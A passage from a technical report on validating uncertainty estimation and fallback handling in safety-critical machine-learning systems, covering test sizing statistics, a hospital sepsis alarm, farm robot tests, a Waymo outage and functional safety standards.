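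Test cases also have to be independent, so assessors should divide and count data by person, patient or machine instead of by image. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared two ways of dividing data on jet engine wear. When they calibrated standard conformal bands on whole engines that the model had not seen, the bands covered 96% of values from new engines. When they chose calibration rows at random, so that the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst range of remaining engine life. The bands were too narrow because the model predicted the familiar engines more accurately than new ones.

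Published data do not always allow this check. The thyroid images came without patient identifiers, so Sadib and colleagues could rule out duplicate images but not different images of the same patient.

The mix of test cases should match the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes drawing test cases from a probability model of those conditions. Testers can include extra cases from rare conditions such as fog if they reweight the results afterwards, as described earlier for calibration images. A random split puts images from the same scanners into both training and test data. Testers can avoid this by holding out entire sites, as *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) did with hospitals.

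Ordinary data contain few serious faults, so testers have to add some, such as mud on the lens, a frozen camera image or a missing blood test. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress that good results under one kind of change don't establish good results under another. Testers should therefore specify each fault, its severity and the acceptable result. When the correct answers aren't available, Fraunhofer HHI's testing service for medical AI, *Uncertainty Quantification Analysis*, can use artificially generated unfamiliar inputs, though Fraunhofer HHI describes this as less direct than testing with known answers.

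### From a bad input to a safe state

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that failures can also arise from interactions between components. To test the entire chain, a tester could drive a machine towards a dummy, block the camera at a recorded moment and measure the time until the machine stands still. With invented delays, the result for an orchard robot travelling at 3 metres per second might be:

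| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the next image and the network processes it | 0.2 s | 0.6 m |
| The estimator waits for three doubtful images | 0.3 s | 0.9 m |
| The handler reacts and the brakes engage | 0.2 s | 0.6 m |
| The robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared | 1.5 s | 2.25 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 4.35 m |

Testers need more than the average time, because a busy computer might add a second in one run out of 100, and the robot would travel another 3 metres in that run. They should count any stop that comes too late as a failure, even if the uncertainty estimate was right. They also need to repeat the test on slopes and with a full load, and to count needless stops during ordinary work. If the fallback is to ask a person, the results should include that person's delays and mistakes.

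In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for software agents. They repeat tasks with injected faults, such as tools that fail to respond, and divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare catastrophic actions.

### How much testing is enough

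As calculated earlier, it takes about 690,000 independent encounters without a failure, or 6.9 million hours, to show with 99.9% confidence that the tractor meets its limit of one missed person in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 tractors that each work 500 hours a year would need nearly 14 years to work that many hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 920,000 encounters.

A shorter test can produce a reassuring average failure probability without justifying much confidence in it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a common Bayesian estimate of the failure probability, (failures + 1)/(trials + 2). After 100,000 encounters without a failure, this gives almost exactly one in 100,000. But under the same assumptions, the true probability still has a 37% chance of being higher.

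Good systems can also fail the test. If the tractor fails in one encounter out of 200,000, it fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only about a 3% chance of getting through 690,000 encounters without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends planning for this with power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be for a good system to be likely to pass. To give this tractor a 90% chance of passing, the test would have to include about six million encounters and allow up to 37 failures.

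Testing the detector and the handler separately does not by itself reduce the number of encounters needed. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the handler has to catch 99% of those misses. Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes 688 misses, all of them caught. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 688,000 encounters, practically the same number as before. Testers could collect misses faster by provoking them with low sun or dummies hidden in crops, but the result is valid only if the handler catches natural misses equally well.

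Two papers from 1993 described these limits for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In testing, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Extending the trend from one program's debugging record, they estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

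Butler and Finelli also showed that test time depends on how often the software receives an input. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the test lasts 1.14 million years for a system that gets ten inputs a second and 1.3 years for one that gets one input a day. The tractor is closer to the second case if we count encounters. A test track that stages one independent encounter a minute could complete 690,000 in 11,500 hours. However, those encounters would have to vary as much as real ones do, so driving past the same few dummies repeatedly would not be enough.

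Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free operation proves. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. They concluded that no method existed for validating such high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty, although the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4.

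### Ways to reduce the test effort

Evidence from before the test can shorten it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state a limited prior belief and then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits it. Suppose that engineers are 90% confident, from earlier models and reviews, that the tractor fails in at most one encounter in a million. The most pessimistic assumption is that the failure probability is either exactly one in a million, with 90% probability, or just above one in 100,000. After n encounters without a failure, the odds that the tractor meets its limit are about

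9 × exp(0.000009n).

Reaching 99.9% confidence takes about 523,000 encounters instead of 690,000. If the engineers start with 99% confidence, they need 257,000, and if they start with 99.9%, they need none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high prior confidence could make the testing feasible for autonomous vehicles. But the result then depends mostly on the prior belief, which needs strong evidence of its own. For simple protective software, that evidence may support a belief that the program has no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that belief for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning.

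Operating experience from one setting is also weaker evidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one set of conditions replace only about 120 scenarios in a less demanding set.

Redundant programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose two detectors each miss 9% of people in the hardest 1% of encounters and 0.01% in the rest, so each misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent within each level of difficulty, both miss the same person about once in 12,000 encounters. That is eight times the tractor's limit, whereas fully independent errors would coincide only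 once in a million encounters.

Simulation can supply millions of encounters cheaply. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long tests practical, but warn that doubts about the simulator and the software that checks the results then limit confidence. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents low sun badly enough to invalidate the result, more runs cannot raise confidence above 99%. They also argue that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single number applies to every case.

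Manufacturers can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation so far justifies a limited period of further operation. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has worked for 10,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of working another 1,000 without one. After 100,000 hours, the chance is 99%. The early stages therefore need other protection, such as attendants or fenced fields. Staged release is probably the most realistic approach for the tractor, but it means accepting some risk before the evidence is complete.

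### Results when conditions change

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that researchers long tested most calibration methods only on data similar to the training data. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), good calibration on such data is a weak predictor of behaviour under distribution shift.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods designed to produce bands with 95% coverage on seven engineering data sets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and engine wear. On familiar data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% on every data set. When the test data came from outside the training conditions, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always give an answer fell to between 40% and 75%. Under a milder shift, most methods' coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage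 points below their average.

In one of the data sets, models based on decision trees learned to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25%. For buildings with 40%, two of them still predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Every tree-based method that had to give a prediction produced ranges that contained at most 4% of the true values. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it used errors measured only where the models were accurate.

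The twelfth method can decline to answer, and did so for 85% of cases under the severe shift. It was usually reliable when it answered, but on the concrete data it covered only 67% of the few cases it accepted. The ensembles' bands tended to be wider where their errors were larger, but they were still too narrow, and coverage averaged 60%. A handler could use such a band to rank cases by risk, but not to bound the error.

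In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied networks that detect cars with a laser scanner. Their software rejected a detection if four separately trained networks disagreed too much or their confidence was too low. They chose the rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain.

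In one comparison, on average 9% of accepted detections were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain, against a trial limit of 10%. The AUC for separating right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reflect the increase in errors. With a stricter limit of 1%, transferred thresholds that still met the limit rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, so the software that plans the vehicle's path would not receive most of the detected cars.

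These results treat every laser scan as independent, although successive scans show the same cars. On that basis, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only five did, and none showed that a threshold had failed. Testing a 1% limit takes at least 368 independent recordings with no wrong detections among those accepted, but the larger of the two validation sets contained only 150 recordings. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these validation sets are too small than that the estimator fails in rain.

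In healthcare, the thyroid system of Sadib and colleagues sends uncertain ultrasound images to a radiologist and otherwise suggests whether to take a biopsy. On images like those used for development, it wrongly advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. They then applied it unchanged to a second data set:

| Measure | Original data | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for recognising malignant nodules | 0.938 | 0.787 |
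| Average gap between stated and observed probability | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 84% |

The handler responded cautiously, but a clinic that had planned for the original rate would have 2.7 times as many images to review. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a more dangerous pattern in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital system. As conditions moved further from the training data, classifiers that can reject uncertain cases began assigning high confidence to wrong answers.

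For agriculture, the nearest evidence comes from models that interpret satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested them with disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, rejecting the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of the rest. This benefit fell to zero as the disturbances became more severe, and for the most overconfident models, rejection lowered accuracy. Under severe disturbance, a handler that relied on those confidence scores would therefore discard a tenth of the outputs without making the rest any safer.

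## Results in hospitals, on farms, on roads and in factories

Tests on stored data can show how often a handler rejects an output, but not what happens next to a patient who gets no score or to the traffic behind a car that has stopped to signal for help. A sepsis alarm in San Diego and the robotaxis of San Francisco provide detailed evidence from everyday use. For farm machines, the public record contains more test procedures than results.

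### A sepsis alarm that can withhold its score

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis hours before doctors are likely to suspect it. COMPOSER first condenses the patient's measurements, and the times when staff took them, into a short list of numbers that depends as little as possible on one hospital's testing habits. It then uses a form of conformal prediction to compare this list with two stored collections of earlier cases, one with sepsis and one without. If the new case is not similar enough to the stored ones, the software labels it indeterminate. Otherwise, a further network calculates a risk score, and a high score triggers an alarm.

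COMPOSER was developed and tested on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two US medical centres. It made more than six million assessments and labelled as indeterminate about 20% of those without sepsis and 8% of those with sepsis. The rates were higher in intensive care (25% to 28% without sepsis, 12% to 14% with it) than in emergency departments (14% to 16% and 7% to 10%). Because there are two collections, developers can control the two rates separately, for example by tolerating more missing data in one of them. COMPOSER reassesses patients repeatedly, so an indeterminate result is often temporary. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant assessment labelled indeterminate.

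At the second hospital, whose data the developers had not used for training, they compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network. Both used thresholds set to catch 80% of sepsis cases:

| | Plain network, intensive care | COMPOSER, intensive care | Plain network, emergency | COMPOSER, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

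Across the study, COMPOSER had 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than the baseline models. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, it would reduce false alarms from about 71 to about 10 per twelve-hour shift.

Abstaining probably accounts for only part of this reduction. COMPOSER also has a first step, missing from the plain network, that makes it less sensitive to differences between hospitals. Setting aside a quarter of the assessments at random would have removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. For abstaining to explain the whole reduction, the indeterminate cases would have to include the great majority of the plain network's false alarms.

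The share of correct alarms hardly changed, which is also odd. If both rows of the table count the same alarms, correct alarms must have become rarer almost as quickly as false ones. This may be because the plain network sounded many repeated alarms for the same patients.

At the first hospital, the researchers compared COMPOSER with the Epic sepsis model. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient per hour, and a larger share of Epic's alarms was correct (36% against 21%). However, COMPOSER's alarms there came a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's. The two systems may also have caught different shares of the sepsis cases, so the false alarm rates alone do not show which system was better.

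Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating cases with many missing values, where a doctor could order more blood tests, from cases that are unusual in other ways. A hospital could also track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and adjust the model if that share rises.

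### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER's alerts on 7 December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the previous two years with 1,152 from the first five months of use. Nurses saw the alerts when they opened a patient's chart, and could answer that they saw no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed 6% of alerts without answering. The departments received 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse.

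After COMPOSER was introduced, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is 17% of the expected deaths and corresponds to 22 additional survivors, though the interval runs from about 3 to 40. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments was also 5 percentage points higher than expected.

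More than half of the estimated benefit, 1.1 points, is a predicted rise in mortality that did not happen. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before COMPOSER. A rise was plausible because the period after COMPOSER was introduced was mostly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but an error in that prediction would change the estimate considerably.

The number of alerts is another reason for caution. If about 20% of them were correct, as in the earlier validation, COMPOSER correctly alerted staff to about 225 patients. At the expected death rate, about 26 of these patients would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 people. The true effect may be smaller, more than 20% of the alerts may have been correct, or these patients may have been sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project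 may have made staff more attentive to sepsis in general.

The study had no control group from the same period and did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Even so, this is better evidence than most clinical models have. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, notes that few models get beyond tests on past data and fewer still have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials.

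The hospitals introduced the predictions, the indeterminate label, the nurses' alert and staff training together, so these results do not isolate the effect of abstaining. Alerts appeared only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate case apparently looked the same to a nurse as a low-risk one. To measure the effect of abstaining, a hospital could run the same network everywhere and decide at random each week whether indeterminate cases can trigger alerts.

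### A second check for doubtful scores

A later version of COMPOSER comes closer to such a comparison. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second check for scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where the original alarm is least certain. A language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Another program uses these signs to rank the possible diagnoses. The alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alarm without this check.

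The researchers ran the system in the two emergency departments in May and June 2024 and evaluated it on 754 visits, 139 of which involved sepsis:

| | COMPOSER alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases found | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

False alarms fell by three quarters without any loss in the share of cases found. The two systems used the same underlying model and were tested on the same patients, so the second check is a much more likely cause of the improvement than in the 2021 comparison. The check could also add alarms for scores between 0.5 and 0.6, which were below the threshold COMPOSER used alone, so its benefit doesn't come only from removing alarms above 0.6.

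Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of these alarms may therefore have been useful, though outside reviewers would have provided stronger evidence. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

This fallback uses computing time instead of a specialist's time, which matters because referral to a person can become unmanageable when the data change, as with the thyroid system described earlier. The tests of that system used stored images, so they do not show how radiologists would have coped or whether patients would have benefited.

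### Test procedures for farm robots

A driverless farm machine can stop for something it cannot identify only if it detects it. Several countries have developed tests of this detection. The British Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) published a sequence of three in 2025. The first uses recorded data. In the second, which ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes, the robot stands still while people, dummies and objects appear in front of its sensors at different distances and angles. The people wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing and may carry a tray or be partly hidden. An observer records how often the robot detects them. A robot must pass this test before it may attempt the third, but the procedure gives no minimum detection rate.

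In the third test, the robot drives along a path 10 to 20 metres long towards an obstacle. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025) requires it to detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within half a second, keep at least 30 centimetres away and never collide. Testers must repeat each trial at least five times.

Five trials reveal little about a detection rate. A robot that misses one obstacle in ten would still have a 59% chance of detecting all five. Testers would need 59 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%. A 95% rate would still allow one miss in 20, far above the driverless tractor's limit of one in 100,000. The British test covers small, slow robots with a footprint below 2 square metres, whose collisions are usually less serious. Even so, it is better suited to finding obvious defects than to supporting an integrity level.

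The test conditions are also mild, with firm, dry ground and lighting of 100 to 1,000 lux for camera systems. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, so the test doesn't cover the low sun and strong glare that blind cameras.

Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, review the Japanese and French procedures, which cover some of these gaps:

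| | Britain | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Small and medium robots | Tractors and rice transplanters | Agricultural robots |
| Stand-in for a person | Standing dummy 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, still or moving | Standard obstacle representing a seated person | Heated child dummy, standing or lying down |
| Difficult conditions | None | None in the detection test | Fog and rain in a special chamber |
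| Role of a person | Observes and scores the test | Supervises the machine from in or near the field | Not part of the detection tests |

The French tests in fog and rain include a run without any obstacle. This run can show whether the weather itself triggers a detection, which would make the robot stop needlessly in such weather. The British testers also record false detections, but the number does not affect whether a robot passes.

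The Japanese tests check what the machine does when it loses contact with its operator. None of the items that Piovaccari and colleagues list measures how well the operator judges an unclear obstacle after the tractor has stopped. Errors in that judgement can account for most failures, as calculated earlier. No internationally recognised certification requires manufacturers to publish such figures.

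In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, Shutske told California's workplace safety regulator about the lack of operating evidence for these machines. Risk assessment usually starts from records of past injuries, which do not exist for new machines, and official injury statistics have only recently begun to identify farm robots. Shutske regards hours of operation without an injury as only a start, and says manufacturers should also record what the machine encountered, how its safety functions responded and how often it came close to an accident. Manufacturers could pool these data anonymously by type of work and sensor.

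A calculation supports this view. Suppose a fleet of tractors works 100,000 hours without hitting anyone. If the tractors meet a person once every 10 hours, that is 10,000 encounters, which support an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate per encounter at 95% confidence, or 30 times the tractor's limit. If they work in remote fields and meet someone once every 1,000 hours, there are only 100 encounters and the bound is about 3%, or 3,000 times the limit. Shutske's presentation recommends what evidence to collect but contains no test results.

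### How robotaxis ask for help

Driverless taxis and lorries can request advice from staff in a remote centre. At Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service in San Francisco, the vehicle starts the request and the agent does not steer. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to follow it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

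This ratio works because requests are usually brief and spread out. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey, in reply to his questions, that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds. Many requests are therefore precautionary. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry must remain safe if no one responds, for example by pulling off the motorway.

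Outsiders cannot check how heavily the vehicles depend on this remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles request it. The report also describes a case the NTSB examined, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case.

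### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car asks an agent to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave its regulator this account of the day:

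| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross the junctions without notable problems |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

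Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

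The cars handled most dark junctions well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings had none. The remaining cases still caused serious disruption. According to SFCTA, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire.

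City dispatchers trying to resolve the problem also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

A simple model with invented figures shows how suddenly this kind of system can break down. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask once every 40 minutes, 20 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask four times as often, once every ten minutes. At first, 80 requests arrive per minute, and the queue grows until 400 cars, half the fleet, are standing still. The other 400 then make 40 requests a minute, which matches what the agents can answer, and each stopped car waits about ten minutes.

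In December the cars' uncertainty had a common cause, and so did the failure of their fallback. A test of one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong, because an agent would have answered within seconds. A designer who assumed that the cars' requests for help were independent would have concluded that a queue of hundreds was practically impossible. This is the same mistake as treating successive images of a dirty road sign as independent, but here it affects availability first and then safety, since a stopped car can block an ambulance.

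Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote agents treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but that design had them wait in the road for an answer. Waymo could instead have designed them to look for a place to pull over after, say, 30 seconds, as they can do if they lose their connection altogether. In December the connection still worked, but the answers were slow.

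Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also now mark a region as having a power cut. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for confirmation at dark lights. In the model above, halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the number of agents, and it costs less.

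The regional marking gives each car information its own cameras could not provide, which is a sound way to reduce uncertainty. It also creates a new common cause of failure. If someone marks the wrong region, or a junction needs an agent's judgement for another reason, many cars may proceed without a check they would otherwise have requested. The marking should therefore replace only the car's check on whether the light is dark.

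The public still cannot judge how well the changes would work. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. San Diego's transit operator worried that robotaxis could block its tram tracks in a similar event. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during disruptions, then approved its expansion to more of the state in August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Staff found that the transit operator's objection was outside the scope of their review, because another agency decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

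A storm in November 2026 showed that flooding, like a power cut, can stop several cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo again suspended its service. A rule for dark traffic lights does not help in a flood. A more general safeguard would limit how many cars may wait in the road at once, whatever the reason, and send the others to the kerb before a queue forms.

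### What factories can measure

Industrial companies have begun to try uncertainty estimation, but accounts of these trials do not always show whether it worked. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute applied its uncertainty wrapper to an existing component from IAV, an automotive engineering company. IAV's staff learned the method in workshops. The description gives no error rates, so it does not show whether the component became safer or more available.

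Factories could obtain such figures more easily than most users of learned software, because the same events recur many times a day and someone can check the result. In an invented example, a camera inspects 100,000 products, of which 1,000 are defective, and on its own would pass 50 of the defective ones. An uncertainty handler sends the 10,000 most doubtful products to a human inspector, including 45 of those 50. If the inspector finds 90% of the defects, about 9.5 defective products leave the factory, or just under one in 10,000. At 20 seconds each, the extra inspections take about 56 hours. A factory could measure each of these figures by re-examining a sample of the products that the camera passed.

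A factory can show with 95% confidence that fewer than one product in 10,000 leaves with a defect by re-examining about 30,000 products and finding no defects. The factory in the example would expect nearly three defects in a sample of that size, so it would need a better handler or a larger sample.

A manufacturer can test a learned detector of people near robots without relying on it. The existing light barrier still stops the robot, while the detector only records when it would have stopped it. Comparing the two records shows how many people the detector missed and how many needless stops it would have caused. If workers approach the robot 50 times per eight-hour shift, a factory with three shifts collects 45,000 approaches in 300 days. A week or two would be enough to show whether needless stops would make the detector unusable.

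Missed people are harder to rule out. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which at just over six approaches an hour means about one miss in six million approaches. A full year without a miss would show only that the miss rate is probably below about one in 15,000 approaches, a bound some 400 times higher than the PL d limit. The factory would therefore still need the light barrier or another safeguard that does not depend on the camera.

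## What standards and laws require of runtime uncertainty handling

No AI-specific international standard or law yet requires a system to estimate the uncertainty of each output, and none sets a figure that such an estimate must reach. Some documents list uncertainty estimates among the measures that can make a system safer, but a manufacturer who adds an uncertainty handler to a robot or a patient alarm has to prove the benefit to a safety assessor in each case.

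The documents also differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone who sells the product, while a standard binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to it. Customers often expect manufacturers to follow standards even when they are not binding. Committees publish technical specifications and publicly available specifications when a subject is too new for a full standard. Technical reports contain information but no requirements.

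### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deals with AI mainly in one row of a table of software techniques. That row covers only AI that corrects faults, so it gives little guidance on a network that detects people. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row more broadly, as discouraging any use of AI at SIL 2 or above on the grounds that AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard neither recommends nor discourages fault-correcting AI at SIL 1, and that another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. Even when the standard lists a technique as "not recommended", developers may still use it if they can justify it to the assessor.

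The rest of ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, is a greater obstacle because it relies on a complete specification. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* concludes that the standard allows AI because it does not mention AI. That argument is weak, because carmakers still have to meet the standard's requirements for specification and verification, which suit learned software badly.

The same table in IEC 61508 also lists fault detection, independent monitors and graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions to keep the essential ones working. An uncertainty handler could count as any of these. Suppose the driverless tractor discussed earlier works 500 hours a year and encounters a person every ten hours. Its detector misses one person in 1,000, or one every 20 years, and the handler has to catch 99% of these misses. A conventional protective function that is needed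 less than once a year, and fails 1% of the time it is needed, is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The handler's target is therefore not unusual. The difficulty is independence, because an assessor can treat the handler as a separate layer of protection only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the detector.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the third edition's software part that national committees voted on, includes AI in its scope but covers it only by referring to outside guidance. BSI's public consultation on the draft identifies that guidance as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to IEC (2026), the first part of the edition also clarifies the scope and refers to external guidance. Developers who want to know how to build a safe learned component will therefore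 have to consult a technical report that contains no requirements and a series that was still in preparation in 2026.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024, and Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is its identical Indian edition. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I** is technology that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards.
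- **Class II** is technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III** is technology for which nobody yet knows such methods.

The classification also depends on what the AI does. Applied to the kinds of system described in earlier sections, the levels of use are:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
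|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that stops a tractor when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automatic decisions | A tool that helps developers design a safety function |
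| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that slows a robot as someone approaches, so that the light barrier has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that steers a rover while a separate controller can always stop it |

At level D, developers can use AI of any class, because conventional measures protect people from its errors. At the other levels, they can use class I AI under existing standards and class II AI with additional requirements, but no suitable requirements are known for class III. Levels A to C assume that the AI stops learning before release.

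The rover that Nesti and colleagues built comes close to level D. Its backup controller uses a laser scanner, and software keeps the neural network from interfering with the controller. This approach is the easiest route to approval, but it works only if a conventional sensor can recognise the danger. A laser scanner may not be able to tell a child lying in tall grass from the grass. If only a learned component can tell them apart, the tractor needs that component at level A1.

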